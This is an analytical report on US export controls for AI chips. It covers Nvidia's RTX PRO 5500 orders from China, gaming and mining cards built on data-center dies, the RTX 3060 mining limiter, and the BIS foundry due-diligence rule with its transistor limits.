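The card's TPP is harder to establish, because it depends on the tensor rate and not just on the number of SMs. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026), a Russian hardware site's account of the announcement, lists the cores, memory and power limit but no tensor rate. Other GB202 cards give an idea of the range. Nvidia's advertised "AI TOPS" figures are FP4 rates with sparsity, so each card's TPP is twice the figure:

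| Card | SMs on | AI TOPS | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 188 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 170 | 3,352 | 6,704 |
| RTX 5090 D | 170 | 2,375 | 4,750 |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 110 | 2,064 | 4,128 |

The RTX PRO 5000's rate comes from Nvidia. With unrestricted tensor cores and the RTX 5090's clock speed, the RTX PRO 5500 would have a TPP of 6,704 and need a license or an exception for China. Nvidia could reduce the TPP to below 4,800 by running the GPU at less than 72% of the RTX 5090's clock speed, but that is implausible for a card with a higher power limit.

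More likely, Nvidia limits the tensor rate, as it does on the RTX 5090 D. A similar limit would give the RTX PRO 5500 a TPP of about 4,750, a figure inferred from the card's reported legal status because no published specification gives it. The card could instead have a TPP above 4,800 and ship under License Exception NAC, but having to notify BIS of each planned sale would make orders worth tens of billions of dollars uncertain.

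If Nvidia has limited the tensor rate, an AI buyer gains little from the RTX PRO 5500's extra SMs. The card has 55% more SMs than the RTX PRO 5000, but it would have at most 16% more TPP, and its memory is only 4% faster. As a workstation card, the RTX PRO 5000 would also fall outside 3A090. The new card still gives Nvidia an exportable workstation product for dies that are too good to cut down to 110 SMs.

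All this assumes that the RTX PRO 5500 is not "designed or marketed" for data centers. With a TPP of 4,750, its performance density would be 6.3, which is high enough to put a data-center product in the upper tier. Calling the card a workstation product roughly doubles the AI performance Nvidia can sell without a license, because the limit for data-center products is a TPP of 2,400.

The card has workstation features, including professional drivers and up to four display outputs. But Nvidia describes it as made for rack-mounted workstations, according to 中华网, and it comes with a blower or liquid cooling. A rack-mounted workstation differs little physically from a server, and it can sit in a data center while its user works at a desk elsewhere.

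ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent intend to use the RTX PRO 5500 mainly for inference, according to Reuters' sources cited in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Those plans don't automatically change the card's status under 3A090. But if Nvidia accepts orders for three million workstation cards from three internet companies, BIS could reasonably ask which market the card is for.

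Exporters normally classify their own products, so Nvidia doesn't need a ruling from BIS to ship a card it considers outside 3A090. "Export-compliant" may therefore mean only that Nvidia and its customers interpret the rule this way. BIS could still impose a license requirement by letter, as it did for the H20.

The Chinese government's position is also uncertain. Demand for the RTX PRO 6000D was weak partly because China's internet regulator reportedly opposed the card in 2025. According to Stan, Chinese companies also hoped Washington would let them buy something better. That hope had faded by October 2026, and they were still short of computing power. The size of the new orders suggests that the companies don't expect Beijing to intervene, but it isn't evidence of official approval.

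### Six million orders and a much smaller supply

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that US restrictions cut the company's share of China's AI data-center chip market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. The RTX PRO 5500 orders would restore a large part of that business through a workstation product.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million cards at about $11,400 each, a total of over $35 billion, according to the Reuters story on BNN Bloomberg. Customers in China had ordered more than six million in total. The figures came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

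The buyers placed these orders at list price but may not have paid for them. Nvidia had already warned that it might not be able to fill them. A buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has a reason to ask for more than it needs, or to place the same order with several suppliers. Six million is therefore a poor estimate of how many cards these companies would install.

On November 4, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cited a Bloomberg report that put the orders at $70 billion, or about $11,000 a card. Total orders may hardly have changed since October, when six million cards at $11,400 would have cost $68 billion. Tom's Hardware reported an increase from $35 billion, but that amount covered only the three largest buyers.

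Smaller companies want the card too. Weimob, which provides online commerce and marketing services, plans a cluster of about 5,000 cards, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). At the bulk price, they would cost about $57 million. Weimob wants to use them to generate images and short marketing videos for merchants. It will lease spare capacity to other companies through a subsidiary, so even Weimob may not know in advance what some of its cards will be running each month.

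Estimates of how many cards Nvidia can supply differ by a factor of 50. The table converts the estimates to H100 equivalents by TPP, assuming a TPP of 4,750 for the RTX PRO 5500.

| Reported supply | What it covers | Cards | Equal to this many H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly 1% of orders | China, over about four months | About 60,000 | 18,000 |
| 5% to 10% of orders | Nvidia's partners, period not stated | 300,000 to 600,000 | 90,000 to 180,000 |
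| At most 3 million cards | The whole world in 2027 | Up to 3,000,000 | Up to 900,000 |

The 1% comes from Bloomberg's sources, who spoke of "some tens of thousands" of cards. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) puts the period at four months, ending in early 2027. Reuters' sources gave the other two figures. The card counts in the first two rows assume total orders of six million.

The figures conflict mostly because they cover different periods. Three million cards a year would average 250,000 a month, or a million in four months at full output. But Nvidia told customers to expect samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, according to Stan. Tens of thousands is believable for a period that covers only the start of production.

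The range of 5% to 10% is harder to interpret. It equals about five to ten weeks of the maximum output for 2027, so it could describe an early round of deliveries. If it covers the whole year, Nvidia either expects to make far fewer than three million cards or plans to send most of them outside China. Actual production could fall well short of the maximum, because two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to give much of its TSMC capacity to Rubin, its next data-center platform, from 2027. TSMC declined to comment.

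### Evidence that the dies came from the RTX 5090

On October 10, 2026, a leaker known as MEGAsizeGPU claimed that "all future GB202 supplies are RTX Pro exclusive". Another account, hongxing2020, shared what it called a factory notice that Nvidia would stop making every version of the RTX 5090, including the Chinese ones. Two days later, a TechRadar writer predicted that Nvidia would announce nothing and would allocate so few chips to the card that it almost disappeared from sale.

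Jeff Fisher, a senior vice president at Nvidia, responded in Taipei on October 16. He acknowledged that supply was tight but said that the card "has definitely not been discontinued". This contradicts the supposed factory notice, but Nvidia could still have sharply cut the number of dies for gaming cards without discontinuing the card.

The strongest evidence came ten days later from the German overclocker der8auer, according to TechRadar. An unnamed board partner told him that it could no longer order the kit of a GB202 GPU and 32 gigabytes of memory that it needs to build an RTX 5090. In earlier shortages, it could still place backorders. Nvidia had never told the partner that the card was at the end of its life.

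A board partner is in a much better position than a leaker to know what Nvidia will sell it. But this account comes from one anonymous company and reached the public secondhand. It also doesn't show why the kits were unavailable, since a memory shortage would stop Nvidia from selling them even if it had plenty of GB202 dies.

A memory shortage would also give Nvidia a reason to favor the workstation card. At the Chinese bulk price, the RTX PRO 5500 brings in $136 per gigabyte of memory, compared with $62 for an RTX 5090 at its launch price. A shortage of either memory or dies could therefore leave fewer RTX 5090s in shops. If memory is the bottleneck, however, some GB202 dies may be in storage rather than in another product.

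Empty shelves are even weaker evidence that Nvidia moved dies to the RTX PRO 5500. Chinese workshops were rebuilding RTX 5090s for AI servers, and their purchases could have emptied the shops without any change in Nvidia's allocation. The shortage may also extend beyond the RTX 5090. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay* reported claims on the Chinese forum Board Channels in November that board partners would get 20% to 30% fewer RTX 50-series GPUs. Most cards in that series use smaller dies, which can't be used in the RTX PRO 5500. If the claims are right, a shift of GB202 dies can't fully explain the shortage.

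RTX 5090s were scarce by October, yet Nvidia planned to deliver only tens of thousands of RTX PRO 5500s by early 2027. If many dies had already moved to the new card, most were presumably waiting for boards or memory. Nvidia might have been building up stock for the launch, or it might have ordered fewer GB202 wafers. If it ordered fewer, the foundry's count would have fallen, and lower production would partly explain the shortage.

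Nvidia has confirmed only that the RTX 5090 is in short supply and still in its range. Because both cards use 170 SMs, Nvidia could move most of the dies, and the prices give it a strong reason to. Together with the board partner's account, this makes a substantial shift likely. But nobody outside the companies involved can say what share of GB202 dies it covers or whether it began before the RTX 5090 ran short.

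### What a shift would do to AI capacity

Moving a die to a workstation card doesn't necessarily increase the computing power available for AI, because many RTX 5090s already run AI models. If the RTX PRO 5500 has a TPP of 4,750, its TPP is 29% lower than the RTX 5090's.

Suppose that Nvidia moves 100,000 dies and that every RTX PRO 5500 runs AI. The result depends on how many of the RTX 5090s would have run AI anyway:

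| Share of RTX 5090s that would have run AI | AI capacity as RTX 5090s (total TPP) | AI capacity as RTX PRO 5500s (total TPP) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 134 million | 475 million | +254% |
| 50% | 335 million | 475 million | +42% |
| 90% | 603 million | 475 million | −21% |

The break-even share is 4,750 ÷ 6,704, or 71%. Above that, the shift reduces the arithmetic capacity available for AI, although it adds a lot of memory. The shift would also move computing power to China if Nvidia fills the Chinese orders with dies from gaming cards that would have stayed in other countries.

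Counting the kits that Nvidia sells to board partners would be better than counting wafers. A kit with a GB202 GPU and 32 gigabytes of memory is meant for an RTX 5090, while an RTX PRO 5500 needs 84 gigabytes. Nvidia's monthly sales of each could show how many dies moved from one card to the other and when, but not how many RTX 5090s were later used to run AI.

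## Data-center dies sold as consumer and mining cards

Dies designed for data centers are usually a better guide to AI capacity than a shared die like GB202. But between 2017 and 2021, Nvidia and AMD sold at least three data-center dies in cards for desktop PCs or cryptocurrency mining.

| | Titan V | Radeon VII | CMP 170HX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Nvidia | AMD | Nvidia |
| Die | GV100 | Vega 20 | GA100 |
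| Die area (mm²) | 815 | 331 | 826 |
| Data-center card with the same die | V100 | MI50 | A100 |
| Launch | December 2017 | February 2019 | September 2021 |
| Price | $2,999 | $699 | $4,299 |
| Compute blocks on, of total | 80 of 84 | 60 of 64 | 70 of 128 |
| Same, on the data-center card | 80 | 60 | 108 |
| HBM | 12 GB | 16 GB | 8 GB |
| HBM on the data-center card | 16 GB | 16 GB | 40 or 80 GB |
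| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 653 | 1,024 | 1,493 |

The compute blocks are SMs on the Nvidia cards and compute units, AMD's counterpart, on the Radeon VII.

### A research card, a gaming card and a mining card

Nvidia launched the Titan V at an AI research conference, seven months after it announced the V100. With the new card, the GV100 die became available to the broader public, as Smith and Oh (2017), in *NVIDIA Announces “NVIDIA Titan V" Video Card*, put it. The Titan V has as many working SMs as the V100 but only three stacks of HBM, while the V100 has four. It therefore has a narrower memory connection, and its memory chips also run slightly slower:

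3,072 bits × 1.7 gigabits a second ÷ 8 = 653 gigabytes a second

The V100 reaches 896 gigabytes a second at the memory width and speed that Neowin lists. The Titan V's missing memory stack may partly explain why the product exists. A package with a faulty stack, or a die with a flaw in part of its memory interface, can't be sold as a V100 but could be sold as a Titan V.

The other reason was demand from researchers who wanted a fast GPU in their own PC. NVIDIA (2017) advertised the Titan V to scientists and gave its deep-learning speed as 110 trillion operations a second. At 16 bits, that is a TPP of 1,760, a third of the RTX 4090's. The technology site bit-tech wrote in *Nvidia announces $2,999 Titan V graphics card* (2017) that the Titan V wasn't a gaming card at all. So although Nvidia sold it to individuals, many of them probably bought it for AI. According to Geeky Gadgets (2017), Nvidia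 allowed each customer only two, which made the card an awkward choice for anyone filling a data center.

AMD aimed the Radeon VII at gamers. According to PC Gamer's *AMD unveils next-gen Radeon VII, launches February 7 for $699*, the 7-nanometer version of AMD's Vega design had until then existed only in Instinct accelerators for deep learning, and AMD wanted to show that it hadn't given up on high-end gaming cards. AnandTech's *AMD Reveals Radeon VII* describes the card as almost exactly what a consumer version of the Instinct MI50 would look like. The two cards have the same number of compute units and the same amount of memory, and the gaming card's top clock speed is 3% higher.

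That similarity was a commercial risk, because a company could buy the $699 card instead of an Instinct. AnandTech reported in its review that AMD had cut back some of the chip's features to differentiate the products. But AMD did not cut back the memory. The Radeon VII's memory bandwidth, 1,024 gigabytes a second, is slightly higher than that of the RTX 4090, which came out more than three years later. AMD had also used HBM in an earlier gaming card, the $499 RX Vega 64 of 2017.

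Nvidia's CMP 170HX is a card for cryptocurrency miners and can't run a display. Miners earn coins by having their computers repeat a fixed calculation called hashing. The card mined Ethereum, then the main currency people mined with GPUs, at 164 million hashes a second (MH/s).

Nvidia probably made the CMP 170HX mining card from flawed dies that couldn't go into an A100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CMP170HX in the Wild With 164 MHps of Ethereum Mining Performance*. The SM counts fit this explanation, since a GA100 die with 80 working SMs has too few for an A100, which needs 108, but enough for the mining card, which needs 70.

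Nvidia also slowed the card's connection to the rest of the computer so that the card would be useful only for mining, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Crypto Mining Processor 170HX Card Spotted with 164 MH/s Hash Rate* (2021). That article lists a four-lane PCIe 1.0 connection, which carries about 1 gigabyte a second in each direction. But TechPowerUp's database and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Flagship Mining GPU, The CMP 170HX, Being Sold For Over $4400* list PCIe 4.0, which would be eight times as fast.

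Even the slower connection wouldn't prevent the card from running a model that fits in its memory, because the weights cross the connection only once. Loading 6 gigabytes of weights would take about six seconds, and the GPU could then read them from its own memory at up to 1,493 gigabytes a second. The card's 8 gigabytes of memory and any cap Nvidia placed on its arithmetic are probably tighter limits.

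### What HBM and advanced packaging prove

All three cards have a GPU die and HBM in one package. An inspector who counted every such package as an AI accelerator would have included Radeon VIIs in gaming PCs and CMP 170HXs in mining warehouses. HBM and advanced packaging make AI use likely but don't prove it. Installation in a server doesn't prove it either, since Nvidia's cloud service runs games on L40G cards.

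These cards probably sold in small numbers, though neither company appears to have published sales figures. The only number available for the CMP 170HX is one Dubai retailer's stock. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's flagship CMP crypto mining GPU now available, costs $4695* reported that the retailer had 238 cards at $4,695 each, which together have as many working SMs as 154 A100s. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Is Ready To Mine Mountains Of Ethereum* reported that a seller in Japan put one up for auction at about $5,300 and found no buyer.

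The card also had little time to sell. HotHardware estimated that it could earn about $330 a month, so a buyer who paid $4,300 would need 13 months to recover the price. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, just over 12 months after the card's launch.

The Radeon VII was much cheaper than the other two cards and had a larger market, so it may well have outsold both.

GH100 has no consumer version, and no other current data-center die with HBM appears to have one. The likely reason is that data-center accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars. As long as AI companies buy all that Nvidia and AMD can make, neither has much reason to put a working die and scarce HBM into a gaming card, and flawed dies can go into slower accelerators. For now, an inspector who assumed that every new HBM package was for AI would make only a small error. The error could grow if demand for AI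 chips fell and the makers had to find other buyers, as Nvidia did for its flawed GA100 dies.

### The attempt to separate gamers from miners

The CMP 170HX was part of a plan to stop miners from buying up gaming cards. NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced two measures in February 2021. The RTX 3060, a gaming card due on February 25, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Miners could instead buy Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMP), a separate line with no display outputs and with chips that fell short of the specification for gaming cards. NVIDIA argued that the mining cards therefore wouldn't reduce the supply for gamers.

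PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* explained that the limit didn't apply to cards people already owned. In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made versions of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080.

Separate mining cards alone would probably have attracted few miners. The table shows why. Its figures come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, except those for the later CMP 170HX.

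| Card | Sold for | Speed (MH/s) | Power (W) | MH/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | Gaming | 98 | 224 | 0.44 |
| RTX 3070 | Gaming | 62 | 117 | 0.53 |
| CMP 90HX | Mining | 86 | 320 | 0.27 |
| CMP 50HX | Mining | 45 | 250 | 0.18 |
| CMP 170HX | Mining | 164 | 250 | 0.66 |

An RTX 3070 without the mining limit did about twice as much mining per watt as the CMP 90HX, though the settings may differ because the gaming figures came from Minerstat, a mining software company, and the CMP figures from Nvidia. AnandTech thought the 90HX made financial sense only at around $600. At half speed and the same power, an RTX 3070 would manage 0.26 MH/s per watt, about the same as the 90HX. Nvidia therefore needed the limit on gaming cards to make its mining cards competitive, except for the CMP 170HX, which had a data-center die and HBM.

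An Nvidia spokesman said that no one could remove the RTX 3060's mining limit because the driver, chip and firmware checked one another, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. In mid-March, less than a month after the launch, Nvidia accidentally lifted the limit in some configurations by releasing a developer driver that contained internal code, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. A later driver restored the limit.

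The limit also had a narrow target. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, an article from the same month, described claims that the card was mining Ethereum at full speed, but noted that the algorithm seemed to belong to another currency, which the limiter didn't look for.

Programmers outside Nvidia gradually found ways around the limit. In August 2021, mining software let limited cards mine Ethereum at about 70% of full speed. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. By then the limit had lasted in some form for more than 14 months, and Ethereum mining ended four months later. For much of the boom, a limited card was therefore worth less to a miner than an unlimited one.

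### Why AI would be harder to limit

Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognize. Every miner ran the same published algorithm, often for weeks without a break, and couldn't switch to another to avoid detection because the network paid only for results from that one.

AI has no single algorithm of this kind. Training and inference consist mostly of matrix multiplications, but their sizes and order depend on the model. A developer can rearrange the work and still get a useful answer.

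Games also multiply matrices, for example when they use DLSS, a feature Nvidia praised when it announced the mining limit. DLSS uses a neural network to turn a low-resolution image into a sharper one, so a driver that slowed all matrix arithmetic would slow it too. A driver could instead look for signs of AI work, such as days of continuous matrix arithmetic with no image on a screen. But some scientific software would also show those signs, and AI operators would have a strong financial reason to make their work look like a game.

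Halving the speed may also deter AI users less than miners. A miner's income is proportional to the card's speed, while the electricity bill may hardly change, so a 50% cut can turn a profit into a loss. A chatbot that produces 45 tokens a second instead of 90 is still usable.

Some limits, like the caps on the tensor rates of the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 D, apply to every program. They don't have to recognize the workload, so disguising an AI model as a game wouldn't get around them. But they can't be set below the speed that games need, and that minimum will rise as games make more use of neural networks.

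### What Nvidia knew about its customers

An earlier mining boom, in 2017 and 2018, left unusually good evidence of how much a seller knows about the use of its cards. Nvidia had launched a separate mining card in May 2017 and reported its sales outside gaming revenue, so they were easy to count. Jensen Huang put them at about $150 million for the quarter Nvidia reported in August 2017, and they were about $70 million the next quarter, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026). Huang also said the mining card met the large majority of miners' demand. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, acknowledged in November that miners also bought gaming cards, but said the amount was difficult to quantify.

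The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later concluded that Nvidia should have told investors more. The SEC's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022) covers two quarters in which gaming revenue was 52% and 25% higher than a year earlier. Nvidia couldn't track which gaming cards went to miners, or when, but some of its salespeople, particularly in China, reported that miners were driving up demand. Other employees' estimates, based on various assumptions, indicated that mining was a significant factor in the growth.

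Nvidia agreed in May 2022 to pay a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC objected that Nvidia had disclosed its mining-card sales but not mining's effect on its gaming business, which gave investors the impression that miners mattered little there. It didn't fault the company for failing to trace individual cards. Nvidia's data-center revenue could similarly mislead someone estimating AI capacity, because it is a precise figure that leaves out every gaming card running AI.

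Nobody has established how much miners spent on gaming cards. Shareholders who sued Nvidia commissioned an analysis that estimated the company understated this spending by about $1.1 billion between August 2017 and November 2018, according to *Nvidia to pay $290 million to settle crypto-mining disclosure lawsuit* (Chowdhary, 2026). The estimate comes from one side of a case that never went to trial. Nvidia denies wrongdoing but agreed in November 2026 to a $290 million settlement, most of which its insurers will pay. A judge will consider preliminary approval in February 2027.

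Purchases were hard to classify partly because the same card could be used for gaming and mining. In August 2018, Huang pointed out that gamers could mine while they slept, which made it hard to say why they had bought the card. An RTX 5090 that runs games in the evening and a language model during the day is hard to classify for the same reason, even if the buyer truthfully explains why they bought it.

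The end of the boom provided rough evidence that miners had been buying many gaming cards. Nvidia told investors that month to expect essentially no more revenue from mining. In November it cut its sales forecast, blaming a sharp fall in demand from miners, and unsold gaming cards took longer than expected to clear. Demand for AI hardware hasn't collapsed in this way, so there is no similar evidence of how many gaming cards people buy for AI.

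Nvidia could probably make an informed estimate of what share of RTX 5090s run AI, using its sales staff's knowledge, its partners' orders and regional demand. A regulator who asked for that estimate would also need to see the assumptions behind it, because Nvidia has reasons to prefer some answers. In 2017 it benefited from attributing sales to gamers, whom investors considered more dependable than miners. Investors now value AI sales highly, but US export rules are more lenient toward cards that Nvidia designs and markets for gaming.

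## The US foundry rule that presumes advanced chips are for AI

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, a Huawei AI processor, and found a TSMC die inside. US sanctions barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had reportedly ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied any links to Huawei.

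Unlike AD102, the Ascend die has no gaming version. The difficulty here was instead that TSMC knew how many dies it had made but not who would end up with them. Three months later BIS issued a rule for foundries, the closest existing law comes to a test of the die itself.

Government officials told the Washington think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated about 2.9 million, from roughly $500 million worth of wafers bought through Sophgo, or about $170 a die, according to a post on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki. Both figures could be right, because the officials gave only a minimum. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two of these dies, so the supply would be enough for 1 million to 1.45 million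 910Cs, before any losses in packaging.

TSMC had some reason to trust the order. Sophgo designs AI chips for tasks such as video analysis, and it apparently has ties to Bitmain, which makes mining machines and depends on TSMC's factories. heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* therefore described any involvement with Huawei as surprising. But the chip closely resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had originally manufactured, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*. TSMC could in principle have compared the two designs. It also knew that the order was for millions of large AI dies, which was a lot for a company that sold video-analysis chips.

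However, a foundry's contract may bar it from examining a customer's design file, and even a foundry that can read the file may struggle to work out the chip's performance. BIS made both points in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the text of the new rule.

BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but this guidance hadn't helped much. A foundry that ships bare dies may never see the HBM, because another company adds it later. BIS also found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the limits in 3A090, the export-control entry for AI chips. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a controlled product.

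### The presumption

The rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31. It reaches foundries in Taiwan and South Korea because they use American technology, software or tools. It works in three steps:

1. The foundry checks whether a logic chip uses a 16/14-nanometer process or anything more advanced, or has non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Nearly all recent processors meet this description, including those in phones.
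2. If so, a foundry or packaging company that wants to export the chip, or transfer it to someone else in the same country, must presume that it belongs in the upper tier of 3A090 and that its designer intends it for data centers.
3. Unless the company can overcome that presumption, it must meet all the license requirements for such a chip.

The presumption about data centers matters most for chips with a TPP below 4,800, which 3A090 covers only if they are for data centers. Without the presumption, a customer like Sophgo could have avoided the controls on such a chip by calling it a gaming product.

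Only foundries and packaging companies have to make the presumption, so it doesn't apply to a board partner exporting a finished RTX 5090 or to a shop selling one. BIS expects it to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to their designer or to a packaging company.

BIS wanted a test based on facts that factory staff could check. A foundry already knows which process it used and can determine the transistor count with the packaging company, but neither fact shows what the chip is for.

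### Who can vouch for a chip

A customer's assurance isn't enough to overcome the presumption unless the customer belongs to one of two groups of designers that BIS trusts. Otherwise the foundry or a trusted packaging company has to vouch for the chip. The original rule worked as follows:

| Who vouches | Who qualifies | What they state |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | One of 33 companies on BIS's list | TPP and performance density, showing that the chip is outside the upper tier |
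| Authorized designer | A company based in Taiwan or certain partner countries that gives the foundry information for BIS | The same |
| Foundry | A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and arms-embargoed countries such as China | Transistor count below the limit |
| Approved packaging company | One of 24 companies on a second list | The same |

The approved designers include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Apple, Qualcomm and Sony. BIS and other agencies selected them for their export record, their history of buying advanced chips and their ability to prevent diversion, among other factors. A company can apply for approval unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

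Authorized status was meant for the many designers that BIS hadn't yet vetted. The partner countries are those in BIS's groups A:1 and A:5, most of which belong to international export-control arrangements. An authorized designer also can't be located in China or have a Chinese parent company. The status was temporary from the start, and BIS planned to limit it after April 13, 2026, to designers that had applied for approval.

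The packaging list includes TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE. TSMC can therefore vouch for a chip's transistor count whether it made the die or only packaged it.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. It is higher for chips without HBM:

| Date of export | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
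| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The rule doesn't mention 2028. BIS presumably meant the 35-billion limit to continue that year, but read literally, the text would return it to 30 billion.

Because of the HBM condition, chips suited to large AI models don't get the higher limits, but chips with GDDR memory do, including nearly all gaming GPUs. As transistor counts rise, the higher limits should help keep ordinary chips from being mistaken for AI accelerators.

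### Counting the transistors

A foundry or packaging company can estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors per square millimeter that the process can achieve:

Approximate transistor count = process density × die area

This usually overestimates the count, because few designs fill the whole die at the maximum density. If the estimate is still below the limit, the company can stop there. If it is near or above the limit, the company can get a better count by running standard design-checking software on the layout file.

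AD102 averages about 125 million transistors per square millimeter. At that density, a die of 240 square millimeters holds 30 billion transistors. A foundry can therefore use die area and process to clear many small chips without examining the customer's design.

The transistor count covers all the advanced logic dies in one package. If a designer splits a 50-billion-transistor chip into two dies and joins them in the same package, the total is still 50 billion. This matters for products like the Ascend 910C, which combine dies this way. But the rule counts each package separately, even if someone later puts two on the same board.

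Sophgo's order would probably have failed under this rule whatever its transistor count. Sophgo is Chinese, so it couldn't have been an approved or authorized designer. TSMC could have relied on the transistor limit only if it had packaged the chip itself or sent it to an approved packaging company. If TSMC was shipping bare dies for packaging in China, it would have had to presume they were controlled AI chips and apply for a license.

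### Reports from the foundry

The rule also requires foundries to send BIS quarterly reports on authorized designers. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the rule's two main purposes are correct classification of chips and direct oversight of designers and packaging companies.

A report lists the designer, its products, and the number of chips sold in the quarter that are, or are presumed to be, in the upper tier of 3A090. The foundry must also include a form with 21 questions about the customer, such as whether the company has no website, whether a shipping agent is the final destination, and whether the quantity is too large for a company of its size. A "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a warning sign that it must investigate before going ahead. The question about quantity might well have prompted a closer look at Sophgo.

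These reports would help someone count AI chips because they combine a foundry's quantities with product names. But the requirement doesn't cover approved designers, including Nvidia and AMD, which design most of the shared dies. TSMC doesn't have to report how many AD102 or GB202 dies it makes for Nvidia, or how many GPU dies it makes for AMD.

### The rule in December 2026

The rule is still in force, though BIS has changed it several times. In February 2025 it corrected the table of license requirements in 3A090. The January version had excluded upper-tier chips from the worldwide license requirement, apparently by mistake.

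In April 2026, a few days before authorized designers had to apply for approval, BIS extended the deadline to December 31, 2026. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) said companies needed more time to apply and officials more time to process the applications. After the new deadline, an applicant keeps authorized status for only 180 days from its application. A designer that applies on the last day would lose the status at the end of June 2027 unless BIS had approved it by then.

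Some in Congress doubted that the government was enforcing the rule. In August 2026 a House member called on it to do so, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

The most important change came on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to AI chips. BIS barred foundries and packaging companies from using the transistor limit for designers in certain countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), in the Korean newspaper ETNews, gives the details. The change covers designers located in China, Russia and other countries in BIS's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, as well as designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places. Such a designer now has to be approved or authorized itself.

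BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia to order chips just below the limit from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. The rule affects openly Chinese designers much more broadly. Because they can't become approved or authorized, a foundry now has to presume that even a small phone processor they design is a data-center AI chip if it uses a 16/14-nanometer process or better.

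The same November rule reduced the number of places where the presumption leads to a license requirement. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license to ship upper-tier chips to any country. The November rule restored the earlier requirements for the three D groups, as Morrison Foerster reports, and added the five new countries. A foundry that can't overcome the presumption should therefore need a license mainly for shipments to those places or to companies with Chinese parents. Companies can comment on the changes until January 19, 2027, so the details may change again.

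### Gaming dies and the 30-billion limit

The table below applies the transistor limits to gaming dies, using Nvidia's counts. None of these dies has HBM.

| Die | Gaming card | Transistors (billions) | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB202 | RTX 5090 | 92.2 | No |
| AD102 | RTX 4090 | 76.3 | No |
| AD103 | RTX 4080 Super | 45.9 | No |
| GB203 | RTX 5080 | 45.6 | No |
| AD104 | RTX 4070 Ti | 35.8 | From 2029 |
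| GB205 | RTX 5070 | 31.1 | From 2027 |
| AD106 | RTX 4060 Ti | 22.9 | Yes |
| GB206 | RTX 5060 Ti | 21.9 | Yes |

AD102 has two and a half times the permitted number of transistors, and GB202 has three times. Both would also far exceed the 2029 limit. Every product made from a given die has the same transistor count, so no transistor limit could separate the gaming cards from the data-center cards. An RTX 4090 and an L40S, for example, both have 76.3 billion transistors, because switching off an SM doesn't remove its transistors.

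Dies from mid-range gaming cards can also exceed the limit. The RTX 4070 Ti has a TPP of 2,564, well under the 4,800 at which gaming cards become controlled, but its AD104 die is over the limit until 2029. The quick estimate could also put GB205 above the 2027 limit of 35 billion transistors. GB205 has an area of about 263 square millimeters, so this would happen if the process density were more than 133 million transistors per square millimeter, only 6% above AD102's average. The foundry would then have to count the transistors from the layout file.

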